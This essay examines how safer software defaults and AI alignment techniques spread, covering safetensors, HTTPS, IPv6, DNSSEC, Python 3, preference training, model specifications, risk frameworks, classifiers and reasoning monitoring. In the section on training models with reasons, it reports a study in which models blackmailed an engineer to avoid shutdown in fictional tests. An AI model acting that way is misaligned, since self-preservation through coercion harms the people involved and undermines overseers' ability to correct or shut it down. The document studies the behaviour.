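In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers listed five attributes that make a new thing spread faster: it is better than what people have, it fits what they already do, it is simple, they can try it first, and they can see it working for others. Rogers later added that preventive innovations spread slowly because their benefit is that something doesn't happen. Safer defaults have this problem because people rarely notice the attacks they prevent.

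Rogers's five attributes don't cover people who are waiting for each other. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, modelled this. They assumed that a user switches once the benefit exceeds the cost, and that the benefit grows as others switch. In the version they used most, the benefit to each user is:

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

Here x is the share of users who have already switched, and M is the benefit once everyone has. Suppose M is 3 and the cost of switching is 1.5, both in hundreds of dollars. The benefit exceeds the cost only when x is above 18%. Nobody wants to be among the first 18%, so adoption stays at zero even though everyone would gain $150 if they all switched.

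Halving the cost to $75 lowers this tipping point to 6%. If the cost stays at $150 but each adopter gets $100 of benefit regardless of whether anyone else adopts, the tipping point falls to 3%. A separate benefit of more than $150 removes the tipping point, as faster loading did for safetensors.

The model can show whether adoption will start, but not how fast it will spread, because it assumes that users switch instantly. It also assumes that all users are alike, but in practice their costs differ and some switch before others.

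Ozment and Schechter noticed another obstacle for methods that prove who sent something. A browser that receives a plain HTTP page can't tell whether the site lacks HTTPS or an attacker has removed it. Refusing every such page would protect users but also block them from every site that hadn't switched to HTTPS. As more sites switch, this would block fewer of them, which is why Chrome could ask users before opening HTTP sites in 2026 but not in 2015.

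Ozment and Schechter also forecast that a US government mandate, free software and useful add-ons would be enough for DNSSEC to spread widely, though they were unsure how fast. Almost twenty years later, APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) put the rate of signature checking at 36% and the share of domains with a complete chain of signatures at 7%. (APNIC hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.) The forecast was more accurate for the organisations that run top-level domains such as .com, which Ozment and Schechter thought had no need to wait for others. According to APNIC Labs, about 92% of top-level domains are signed, but only 4.3% of the names under .com are.

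*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) examined eight cases and concluded that a protocol's initial success depends most on whether it meets a real need and whether early adopters benefit even if the rest of the internet does nothing. Technical quality mattered little. WEP, an early security method for wireless networks, had serious flaws but spread widely because there was no alternative and anyone could turn it on for their own network.

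Security also mattered little at the start, partly because attackers tend to ignore a protocol until many people use it. An advocate therefore shouldn't assume that a method will spread because it is safer. Thaler and Aboba also warn that it usually takes five to ten years to tell whether a protocol has failed.

### From Python 2 to Python 3

Python 3, released in December 2008, was not compatible with Python 2. Even `print "hello"`, the first line many programmers learn, stopped working. Owners of existing programs had to revise and test them, often for no benefit their users could see. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Maciej Fijalkowski, a developer of the Python implementation PyPy, said he couldn't tell users that PyPy hadn't improved for months because the team had been upgrading source code that users would never see.

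Linux distributions, which supply Python to many programmers, switched gradually from Python 2 to Python 3. Coghlan (2015), a Python developer, reported that Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora had nearly finished making the switch in their default installations and were keeping Python 2 available for download.

In surveys, the share of developers who mainly used Python 3 was 20% in 2014, 40% in 2016 and 75% in 2017. The early figures come from separate surveys, so differences between their respondents could explain part of the rise. A sceptic on the mailing-list thread *Python Developer Survey* asked how many of the Python 3 users were students who would abandon the language after their course. But JetBrains' *The State of Developer Ecosystem Survey in 2018* found a rise from 53% to 75% between two rounds of the same survey.

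Many of the new Python 3 users had probably never used Python 2. In JetBrains' *Python Developers Survey 2018 Results*, Python 3's share was 84% overall, 90% among data scientists and 82% among web developers. JetBrains suggests that many data scientists had only recently started using Python, while web developers had old code to maintain.

Python's developers stopped maintaining Python 2 in January 2020, after most people had already stopped using it. Sargent's *Python 2 no longer maintained, but still used* reports that a tenth of developers still used it in 2019. It also cites a survey by the software company ActiveState in which half of companies had no plan for the end of support.

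### Seven migrations compared

The table adds IPv6, DNSSEC and Python to the four migrations covered earlier. "New use" means whatever researchers counted in each case, whether new model repositories, new lines of code, page loads, users or developers, so the years to half are only roughly comparable.

| Migration | Available | Years to half of new use | Years to default | Old option removed? | Benefit to a lone adopter | Cost per unit | Gatekeeper | Mandate |
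|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle to safetensors | 2022 | Under 4 | 1, in Transformers | Only for saving in Transformers | Faster loading | Near zero with the converter | Hugging Face | None |
| C++ to Rust on Android | 2015 | 10 | 4, as Google's preference | No | Fewer flaws, faster reviews | Training, then low for new code | Google | Voluntary guidance |
| HTTP to HTTPS | 1994 | 22 | 32, with Chrome's prompt | No | Small for most sites | High until 2015, then low | Browser makers | Card companies, US agencies |
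| AngularJS to newer frameworks | 2013 | Unknown | No shared default | Support ended in 2022 | Simpler code | High | Google, for support only | None |
| IPv4 to IPv6 | 1995 | 30 | Varies by network | No | Small, unless short of addresses | High | None | US agencies, a few countries |
| Plain DNS to DNSSEC | 2005 | Not reached after 20 | Not yet | No | Small | Manual work, risk of outages | ICANN, for .com and similar | US agencies |
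| Python 2 to 3 | 2008 | About 8 | About 7 | Support ended in 2020 | Small for a working program | Medium | Python's developers | None |

Safer defaults tend to spread faster when they benefit someone who adopts them even if no one else does. Safetensors and Rust offered a clear benefit of this kind and reached half of new use within ten years, while IPv6 and DNSSEC offered little and have spread slowly. Python 3, the main exception, spread faster than its small benefit to existing programs would suggest, probably because so many newcomers had no old programs to convert.

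The same thing happened with IPv6. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) notes that older operators wanted a return on the IPv4 equipment they had already bought, while newer ones, such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, could save money by starting with IPv6. The table has no column for how quickly newcomers arrive, which may matter as much as any column it has.

Adoption also seems to speed up when a safer default becomes cheaper or easier to adopt, and the best evidence comes from migrations where this happened partway through. HTTPS had existed for 21 years when free certificates arrived, and a year later it accounted for more than half of page loads on desktop Chrome. For DNSSEC, several national registries, including those of Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic, now update the signature records automatically. APNIC reports that most of these registries are in places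 where DNSSEC use is high, though countries with more interest in DNSSEC may have automated first.

A gatekeeper can speed up a migration or hold it back. Registries for .com and similar domains can't automate DNSSEC without approval from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, and .com alone has 42% of the world's domains. A forecaster should therefore check what the gatekeeper has promised to do, as well as whether one exists.

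Defaults are harder to judge from the table because each migration has several of them. For HTTPS, the table counts Chrome's prompt, which came ten years after the halfway point, but some web hosts had turned HTTPS on for their customers much earlier. A clearer case is Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), which lets network equipment signal that it is overloaded without discarding data. Thaler describes how early attempts to use ECN crashed some home routers, and firewalls began to block it. In the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers started accepting ECN by default whenever the other computer asked for it, which carried almost no risk. Support among the million most popular websites rose from near zero in 2008 to 65% in late 2014, but few computers asked for ECN, so it was still little used.

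Three columns are poor predictors. The year a method became available predicts little, as HTTPS shows. The old option was removed only after most new users had switched, so its removal can't explain early growth, though announcing it in advance may have helped. Government mandates go with slow adoption, probably because governments step in when adoption has stalled. The US government ordered its agencies to adopt HTTPS, IPv6 and DNSSEC. The first two took more than 20 years to reach half of new use, and DNSSEC had not reached it after 20. Thaler also found that tax incentives for IPv6 in Japan and South Korea, and mandates for companies in Belgium and Singapore, were mostly not enough to drive much adoption.

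Seven cases can't settle any of this. Most are here because they succeeded well enough for people to study them, and methods that nobody adopted leave few records. Several causes usually changed at once. Knowing that adoption was slow also makes it easy to judge that a lone adopter gained little, so a forecaster should write down the expected benefits before looking at the adoption figures.

### Extending a curve

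Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again at the end. The simplest version is the logistic curve, in which the log-odds rise by the same amount every year. If p is the share that has adopted, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50%.

In October 2017, Schechter reported that HTTPS protected 64% of Chrome's traffic on Android, up from 42% a year before. The log-odds were:

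2016: ln(0.42 / 0.58) ≈ −0.32

2017: ln(0.64 / 0.36) ≈ 0.58

The log-odds rose by 0.90 in a year. Adding another 0.90 gives 1.47 for October 2018, which converts back to a share of 1 / (1 + e^−1.47) ≈ 81%. The same steps give 90% in the summer of 2019 and 98.5% in October 2021.

The curve matched the later figures quite well. The share was 76% at some point in 2018, and the curve reaches 76% in June of that year. Thompson and colleagues put the share at 95–99% across the systems Chrome runs on by about 2020, when the curve for Android is at 96%.

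The same calculation would have been less accurate in other cases. The table uses two early figures in each case to forecast a later one. The ECN forecast is based on the assumption that the 2011 and 2012 measurements were a year apart.

| Case | Figures used | Forecast | Result | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS in Chrome on Android | 42% in 2016, 64% in 2017 | 81% in October 2018 | 76% during 2018 | 0.3 |
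| HTTPS by default, top 100 sites | 37% in 2016, 71% in 2017 | 91% in October 2018 | 83% during 2018 | 0.7 |
| Python 3 | 20% in 2014, 40% in 2016 | 52% in 2017 | 75% | 1.0 |
| Python 3 | 40% in 2016, 75% in 2017 | 93% in 2018 | 84% | 0.9 |
| ECN on popular websites | 11% in 2011, 30% in 2012 | 84% in 2014 | 65% | 1.0 |

If the two HTTPS results date from July 2018, those forecasts missed by only about 0.1 and 0.4. Even so, four of the five forecasts were too high, and all four started from a period of unusually fast growth. The other was too low and started from a slow period. People tend to notice a migration and start forecasting just after a surge in growth, so they should expect some slowing.

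Forecasters also can't predict large organisations' decisions from a smooth curve. In the year that Yahoo Japan and other big sites made progress in switching to HTTPS, Japan's HTTPS share on Windows rose by 1.00 in log-odds, compared with 0.63 in the United States. A forecaster would have learned more by asking those Japanese companies about their plans than by extending the national curve.

The logistic curve also assumes that everyone can eventually switch, which isn't true of home routers and similar devices. If only 95% of page loads could ever switch, the formula would become ln(p / (0.95 − p)). For Android, this would lower the 2018 forecast from 81% to 80% and the 2021 forecast from 98.5% to 94%. The forecaster can therefore learn almost nothing about the ceiling from early figures, and has to estimate it by asking who can't switch.

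Some migrations don't follow an S-curve. York (2015), in *Google Stats Now Showing Over 8% IPv6*, wrote that IPv6 was on a path where "it is just going to happen". It kept growing, but didn't reach half of Google's users until 2026. A logistic curve through the 2015 and 2026 figures gives about 72% in April 2030. But growth since 2018 has been close to a straight line, at about 10 percentage points every three years, as a reader called Paul L points out in a comment on APNIC's article. At that rate, the figure for April 2030 would be only 63%.

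The result also depends on who measures it. APNIC's own figure for 2026 is 42%, because APNIC weights each country by its estimated number of internet users. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objects that IPv6 makes up only about 10% of traffic at a large Seattle exchange, where networks pass data to each other. Much of the video people watch doesn't pass through such exchanges, because providers keep copies inside their own networks. The same measure can also vary by date. Felt and colleagues found more HTTPS use on weekdays than at weekends, and dips on some systems over Christmas, so a forecaster should compare figures from the same time of year.

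### A checklist, applied to pickle

1. What exactly will you count, and what are the latest figures? For example, anyone forecasting whether servers that connect AI models to outside tools will require a login could start with the 2026 study of authentication cited in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026).

2. Would switching pay for someone who was the only one to do it? If not, expect little growth until somebody covers the cost or organises a group to switch together.

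3. When did switching become cheap, or when will it? Count the years from that date.

4. How fast are newcomers arriving, and what will their software do if they choose nothing?

5. Which gatekeepers could change that default or block the change, and have they announced a date?

6. Who can't switch? Use the answer to set the ceiling.

The move away from pickle in new Hugging Face models is unfinished, and it is a good case to forecast because Qin and colleagues have published a baseline that others can check. They found pickle in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Most answers to the checklist suggest this share will keep falling, since safetensors benefits an adopter even if nobody else switches, takes almost no effort to adopt for an ordinary model, and is the default in Transformers. But PyTorch's own saving function still writes pickle, and some models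 can't easily use safetensors, so the share probably won't reach zero.

We have only one figure for new repositories, so we have to use a growth rate from another technology. If the log-odds of avoiding pickle rise by 0.23 a year, as for IPv6, the share of new repositories with pickle will fall to 7.5% in the next year. If they rise by 0.90, as for HTTPS on Android, it will fall to 4%. The slower rate seems more likely, because the publishers still using pickle probably have unusual models or old habits.

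A reasonable forecast is therefore that 7% of popular repositories created between July 2026 and June 2027 will contain pickle, as measured by Qin and colleagues' method. The five forecasts in the table missed by up to about 1.0 in log-odds, and an error of that size in either direction gives a range of 3% to 17%. The result has perhaps an 80% chance of falling inside this range and about a two-in-three chance of being below last year's 9.3%.

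The main risk to this forecast is a change to PyTorch's saving function. PyTorch took about two years to make its restricted loader the default after introducing it as an option, and it has supported loading safetensors only since July 2026. The chance that a stable version will save ordinary models as safetensors by default before the end of 2027 is therefore about 10%. If PyTorch announces such a change, this forecast's figure for later years should be lowered, because newcomers who now create pickle files without choosing to would stop once they updated.

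## How alignment techniques have spread between AI companies so far

Outsiders can't inspect how a company trained its models, so most evidence about the history of alignment techniques comes from what companies choose to publish. A technical paper about a model is good evidence that its developer used the techniques it describes at least once. A policy document shows only what a company intends, and similar plans at two companies are weak evidence that either learned from the other.

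### Training on human preferences

Preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback, began at OpenAI and DeepMind at the same time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues from both companies taught programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. People had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did, and some new behaviours took only about an hour of a person's time to teach.

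The model that learns to predict these choices is called a reward model. It gives each option a score r and usually assumes, as *B-Pref* (2021) describes, that the probability of a person preferring A to B is:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. When a person chooses B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. The formula treats people's mistakes as random. If the people comparing answers consistently prefer confident ones, the reward model will learn to score those answers higher.

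In 2022, OpenAI used the method to make its language model GPT-3 follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how people wrote examples of good answers and then compared the model's own answers, mostly to prompts that customers had submitted. The new models, called InstructGPT, had the same architecture as GPT-3. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A company could therefore offer a better product that was much cheaper to run.

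A company can adopt the method without redesigning its model, but it needs people to compare answers, prompts that resemble real requests, and engineers who can keep the training stable.

Soon after OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train InstructGPT, other companies adopted the method. Anthropic published its own version in April 2022, and DeepMind used it that September for a chatbot called Sparrow. Meta trained Llama 2 on more than a million human comparisons, according to its July 2023 report. The method took almost five years to get from Atari games to InstructGPT, then 16 months to reach three more major developers, including DeepMind, which had helped invent it.

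Some of this spread happened because people changed jobs. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper at OpenAI, later helped found Anthropic. Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. Anthropic's early use of preference training therefore doesn't show how easily a company without such experts could have adopted it.

### Written statements of intended behaviour

In December 2022, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on a written list of principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises it using one of the principles and rewrites it, and the company trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, an AI model chooses which of two answers fits the principles better, and the company uses these choices to train a reward model, as it would use people's choices. This replaces much of the human labour, but people still have to write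 good principles and check what the model learns.

Anthropic published the principles for its Claude models, called a constitution, in May 2023. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (July 2025) noted that this was still the only public version, so outsiders didn't know which principles the current models used. Anthropic also trained on human feedback and selected character traits, which made it hard to tell how much the constitution contributed. Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026. JD Supra's legal news article *What Kind of Person Is Your AI?* describes, without naming the company, an 84-page constitution from that month that explains to the model why certain behaviours matter.

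OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. It ranks instructions in a "chain of command", with OpenAI's rules first, then those of the developer who builds a product with the model, then the user's. Text from elsewhere, such as a web page, has no authority. For example, if a furniture shop's developer tells the model to discuss only furniture, the model should decline a customer's request for a poem about the sea. It should also ignore any instruction on a web page to send out the shop's customer list.

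OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* that its models did not yet fully reflect the document. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) quotes the same admission about the 29 October 2026 revision. The text of a specification is therefore poor evidence of how a model behaves.

The 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also updated the chain of command, added guidance on using context and removed most of the detailed style rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. It still consists of rules for action, whereas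 Anthropic's constitution emphasises character. Mowshowitz thinks this difference may have grown, partly because OpenAI dropped sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious.

Few other companies have published anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute repeated its check in November 2025 and found no detailed specification for six of the eight companies: Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, also found specifications only from Anthropic and OpenAI. It counted only stand-alone documents that companies use in training, which excluded Meta's acceptable-use policy and the instructions that xAI gives its model at the start of a conversation.

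Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI in September 2026. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the company had worked on it for five to six months and planned to train its own models on it after six weeks of public comment. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts. Microsoft did not adopt all of Anthropic's views. Anthropic is uncertain whether Claude could have moral status, while Microsoft states in its draft that its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might have rights.

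The count of companies with a public specification is a minimum, because others may have a private one. Wikiwand's *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, reports that the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers asks signatories to provide a specification. Google and xAI have signed it.

Even among companies that publish specifications, models can behave differently. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote over 300,000 requests in which two reasonable principles conflict and sent them to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Models from different companies prioritized different principles. They also found thousands of cases where a specification contradicted itself or was open to several readings. A company that copied another's specification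 would still have to settle such cases itself, and might settle them differently.

### Frameworks for severe risks

A framework for severe risks sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what the company will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first major one in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies at a government summit in Seoul promised to publish their own frameworks.

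By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced AI models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found nine common elements, including some form of oversight and a plan for updating the policy. But NVIDIA and Cohere give more attention to risks in particular fields, while xAI and the coding company Magic rely more than most on numerical test scores.

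The companies could have ended up with similar frameworks without copying one another. They had made the same promise to the same governments, and METR offers them advice and example drafts, as its *Published company policies* explains.

As more companies published frameworks, some of the earliest to do so weakened theirs. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The index also found that several companies had published fuller frameworks as US and EU legal deadlines approached. A count of companies with frameworks would miss that one of the strongest commitments in them had become weaker.

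### Classifiers and readable reasoning

Many companies run a separate, smaller model that screens what users ask and what the main model answers. OpenAI has offered developers a free screening tool since 2022, and Meta released one called Llama Guard in December 2023. In January 2025, Anthropic published a way to train screening models from written rules. A language model uses the rules to write thousands of examples of allowed and forbidden requests, and the screening models learn from these. When a company changes its rules, it can generate new examples instead of paying people to label them.

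In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers reduced the share of attacks that got forbidden answers from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the computing needed to run the model by about 24%. Anthropic began using classifiers of this kind in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, to block help with weapons that could kill many people. In July 2025, OpenAI's safety report on ChatGPT agent described a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology and a second model that examines them. Two months is little time to build and test such a system, so OpenAI had probably started before Anthropic's launch.

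The newest of the five practices is keeping a model's written reasoning readable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can check it for signs of trouble. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations asked developers to measure how well this monitoring works and to consider it when deciding how to train a model. Microsoft's 2026 draft has a broader requirement that the company's AI communicate in ways humans can understand.

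Little evidence shows how far companies have acted on these statements. A company keeps a model's reasoning readable largely by avoiding certain kinds of training, and outsiders can't see whether it has avoided them. Some experts on the AI Safety Index's panel doubt the value of reading a model's reasoning, because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it.

### Teaching a model the reasons for its principles

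In May 2026, Anthropic reported that a model behaves better if its training explains why some actions are right. That October, OpenAI announced that it was exploring new ways to teach its models the values in its Model Spec and why they matter. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional situations where they could do something unethical to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations only reduced bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant explaining its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.

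The researchers then tried training examples that were less like the test. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The new examples worked as well as the best earlier training data but used one twenty-eighth as much text. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without this rewriting, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%. A company that copied the general idea but not this step could easily conclude that the technique doesn't work.

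OpenAI's announcement came 174 days later and is much less specific. Newsroom America reports that the company will share results in future updates. Without a description of the method, we can't tell whether OpenAI is using ethical advice, documents about its principles or something else.

OpenAI also had its own reasons to work on this. In December 2024 it had published deliberative alignment, a method that teaches models the text of safety rules and trains them to reason about those rules before answering. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. Anthropic had faced much the same problem, because its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, which were no longer enough once models began using tools and acting by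 themselves. Companies that sell similar products and face the same problem may well arrive at similar solutions.

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from the similarities between the companies' documents. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec as echoing Anthropic's Constitutional AI. JD Supra, writing about the leading companies' earlier documents, said each company had reached the idea independently. Neither source gives evidence of how the ideas spread.

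A rough calculation shows how little the resemblance should change anyone's mind. Suppose that before October someone thought there was a 30% chance that OpenAI would take up Anthropic's finding. Suppose also that OpenAI would make such an announcement with 90% probability if it had, and with 60% probability if it hadn't, because it was already working in this direction. After the announcement, the chance that OpenAI had taken up the finding is:

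(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

The figures are invented, but the probability rises only modestly unless the announcement would have been very unlikely without Anthropic's work.

Better evidence would be a citation, a statement from someone who worked on the project, or an unusual detail that the two methods share, such as training on advice to users in order to change how the model itself acts. The comment in SGLang's code that credits vLLM is one example. Reuse of a published specification may leave no such evidence. OpenAI has placed the Model Spec in the public domain, so another company can reuse its text without credit.

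### What the scorecards measure

The AI Safety Index is the best-known comparison of AI companies' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes it about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. These are the top three overall scores, with the latest figures from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and the earlier ones from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025):

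| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |

OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03, but that took it across the boundary at 2.3 and lowered its grade from C+ to C. One slightly stricter expert could have caused a change that small.

The lower rankings changed more. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. Meta's rise may not mean much, because only 0.07 points separated it from xAI in December. But xAI's score must have dropped from 1.17 to below 0.7, the cutoff for an F, which is too large a change to dismiss.

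Companies scored better on publishing information than on planning for the most serious dangers. In the index's two-page summary, grades for information sharing ranged from B+ to D-. For existential safety, which covers plans to keep control of AI far more capable than today's, the highest grade was D+, and six of the nine companies got an F.

The overall score is a poor measure of whether a technique has spread because it combines many things. A company could adopt a better training method and still lose points over its military contracts or its treatment of whistleblowers. The institute's separate check on specifications is more useful here because it gives a clear answer for each company. METR's review similarly records what each policy contains without grading it. Both depend on published documents, so neither can show whether a company follows its policy.

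### Defaults in open training libraries

Small developers usually download a model instead of training one from scratch, then adapt it with free software such as Hugging Face's TRL library. These libraries have made preference training far easier. In 2023, researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. TRL soon included DPO, so a developer with a file of answer pairs can now run the training with a few lines of code.

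However, the library has no default for what counts as a good answer. It trains the model to prefer whichever answer the developer's data marks as better. In October 2023, a team at Hugging Face used DPO to build a chatbot called Zephyr, using another AI model's judgments instead of people's. The team wrote in the model's description that this training had not covered safety, so the model could produce harmful answers. When Transformers made safetensors its default, everyone who saved a model got the safety benefit, whereas a developer who uses TRL gets a safer model only if the data rewards safe behaviour.

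Numerical defaults can matter too. DPO has a setting that limits how far training moves the model from its starting point, and TRL turns it on by default. In TRL's 2025 documentation, the corresponding limit was off by default for GRPO, a popular method from DeepSeek that generates several answers and rewards the ones that score above average. Leaving the limit off saves memory and makes training faster. But a developer who uses GRPO with these defaults on a safety-trained model has no built-in protection against losing some of that safety training. How much the model loses depends on what the developer rewards and for how long.

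Example scripts and datasets probably influence small developers more than these numbers do, because newcomers need data and often use whatever the tutorial uses.

### Which practices spread fastest

| Practice | First published | Documented use elsewhere | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | June 2017 | Anthropic in 2022, Meta in 2023 | Technical papers |
| Written statements of behaviour | December 2022 | OpenAI in 2024, Microsoft's draft in 2026 | Published documents |
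| Frameworks for severe risks | September 2023 | Eleven more companies by December 2025 | Published documents |
| Classifiers trained from written rules | January 2025 | A comparable system at OpenAI in July 2025 | Company safety reports |
| Keeping reasoning readable | July 2025, jointly | A related rule in Microsoft's 2026 draft | Statements of intent |

Frameworks spread to the most companies in the shortest time, reaching eleven more in 27 months. Customers gain little from them directly, so usefulness to customers can't explain their spread. Government pressure is a better explanation, and writing a framework costs a company much less than changing how it trains its models. The four companies that weakened their promises to pause did so when keeping them might have become expensive.

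Usefulness to customers seems to explain why preference training spread so quickly after 2022. The 2017 paper had already shown that the method worked, but only on games and simulated robots. InstructGPT showed that preference training made a language model better at what customers wanted, and ChatGPT's success later in 2022 made this obvious to competitors. Companies were willing to pay for large numbers of human comparisons because they got a better product, which was also somewhat safer.

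It is harder to explain why only three of the major companies had published written statements of how their models should behave by late 2026, since these statements help developers predict what a model will do and take little work to write. Some companies may hesitate because critics could point to every case where the model departs from a public statement. Others may have statements that they keep private. Five practices are too few to show which explanation is right, and companies have more reason to publicise a technique that makes them look responsible than one that gives them an advantage.

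Training on reasons could further test whether usefulness to customers speeds adoption. It needs little extra data, and companies that sell AI agents have a commercial reason to stop those agents from misbehaving. If usefulness matters as much as the history of preference training suggests, several companies should describe such training in their technical reports within the next year or two, even if no government asks for it.

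## How to get an alignment technique adopted by other companies

Another company is more likely to adopt an alignment technique if the alignment tax, the sacrifice it requires, is small. Wiktionary traces the term to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano was concerned that an AI that robustly tries to do what its owner wants might be less competent. Yudkowsky had also written about the added development time, in his 2017 article *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, where AGI means an AI about as capable as people at most tasks.

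The LessWrong forum's entry on the *alignment tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, a company loses nothing by aligning its model and has no reason to release an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the model removes everything useful about it. OpenAI's InstructGPT was in between. Training on human preferences made it worse at some standard reading and translation tests, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text into that training.

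Christiano distinguished two ways to deal with the tax. Companies can be willing to pay it, or researchers can reduce it.

### When a company will pay the tax

In a simple model of adoption given by a Redwood Research staff member, a company will align its AI if the pressure to use reliable techniques is greater than the inconvenience of using them. Redwood develops alignment techniques, and its work aimed to reduce that inconvenience (Buck, 2021, *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*, reply under *How do we know the AMA answers are coming from real Redwood staff and not cleverly trained text models?*).

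Pressure to adopt a technique can come from a company's leaders, staff, customers or government. A technique can be inconvenient for reasons other than money. For example, one that needs hundreds of people to compare answers is awkward for a company whose researchers are used to working only with code, even if the company can easily afford the wages.

The model helps explain why a company has not adopted a technique. If the technique takes little effort or money to adopt and the company has ignored it, an advocate needs to increase the pressure, for example by getting a large customer to ask about it. If the company's engineers tried the technique and gave up, better software will help more. If the technique makes the product clearly worse than competitors' products, neither pressure nor better software may be enough.

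However, pressure and inconvenience have no units of measurement, so almost any outcome can seem to fit the model afterwards. An advocate should estimate both in writing before approaching a company, then compare the estimates with the reasons the company gives for its decision.

### Whether companies share safety work

Companies benefit when their competitors' models behave well, which gives them a reason to share safety research that doesn't apply to most other research. If a model fails at a task, a competitor can win the customer by showing that its own model succeeds. But competitors of a company whose model blackmails a customer can't easily prove that theirs never would, because such behaviour is rare, and the customer may stop trusting AI products in general. Each company also pays the full cost of safety research that partly benefits its competitors, so it will probably do too little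 of it.

Some companies do share a lot. Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution* under a licence that lets anyone use the text for any purpose without permission. OpenAI has published an alignment experiment that mostly didn't work, which can save other companies from repeating it.

*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay from 2025, gives several commercial reasons for keeping safety research private. A company may want customers to see it as the only safe supplier, or want a head start if governments tighten the rules. It may also hide a technique it considers too expensive, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it. The essay suggests that ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write a good paper, probably explain most unpublished work.

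The essay also collects accounts from staff, which differ even within one company. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI published most of its research on threats to human survival. Steven Adler, a former employee, had met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to those threats. The Financial Times reported that some generative AI papers at Google DeepMind had to wait six months before publication. Anthropic researchers said they were generally free to publish, but were limited by the effort involved. These accounts are more than a year old, and there are too few of them to estimate what share of safety work stays private.

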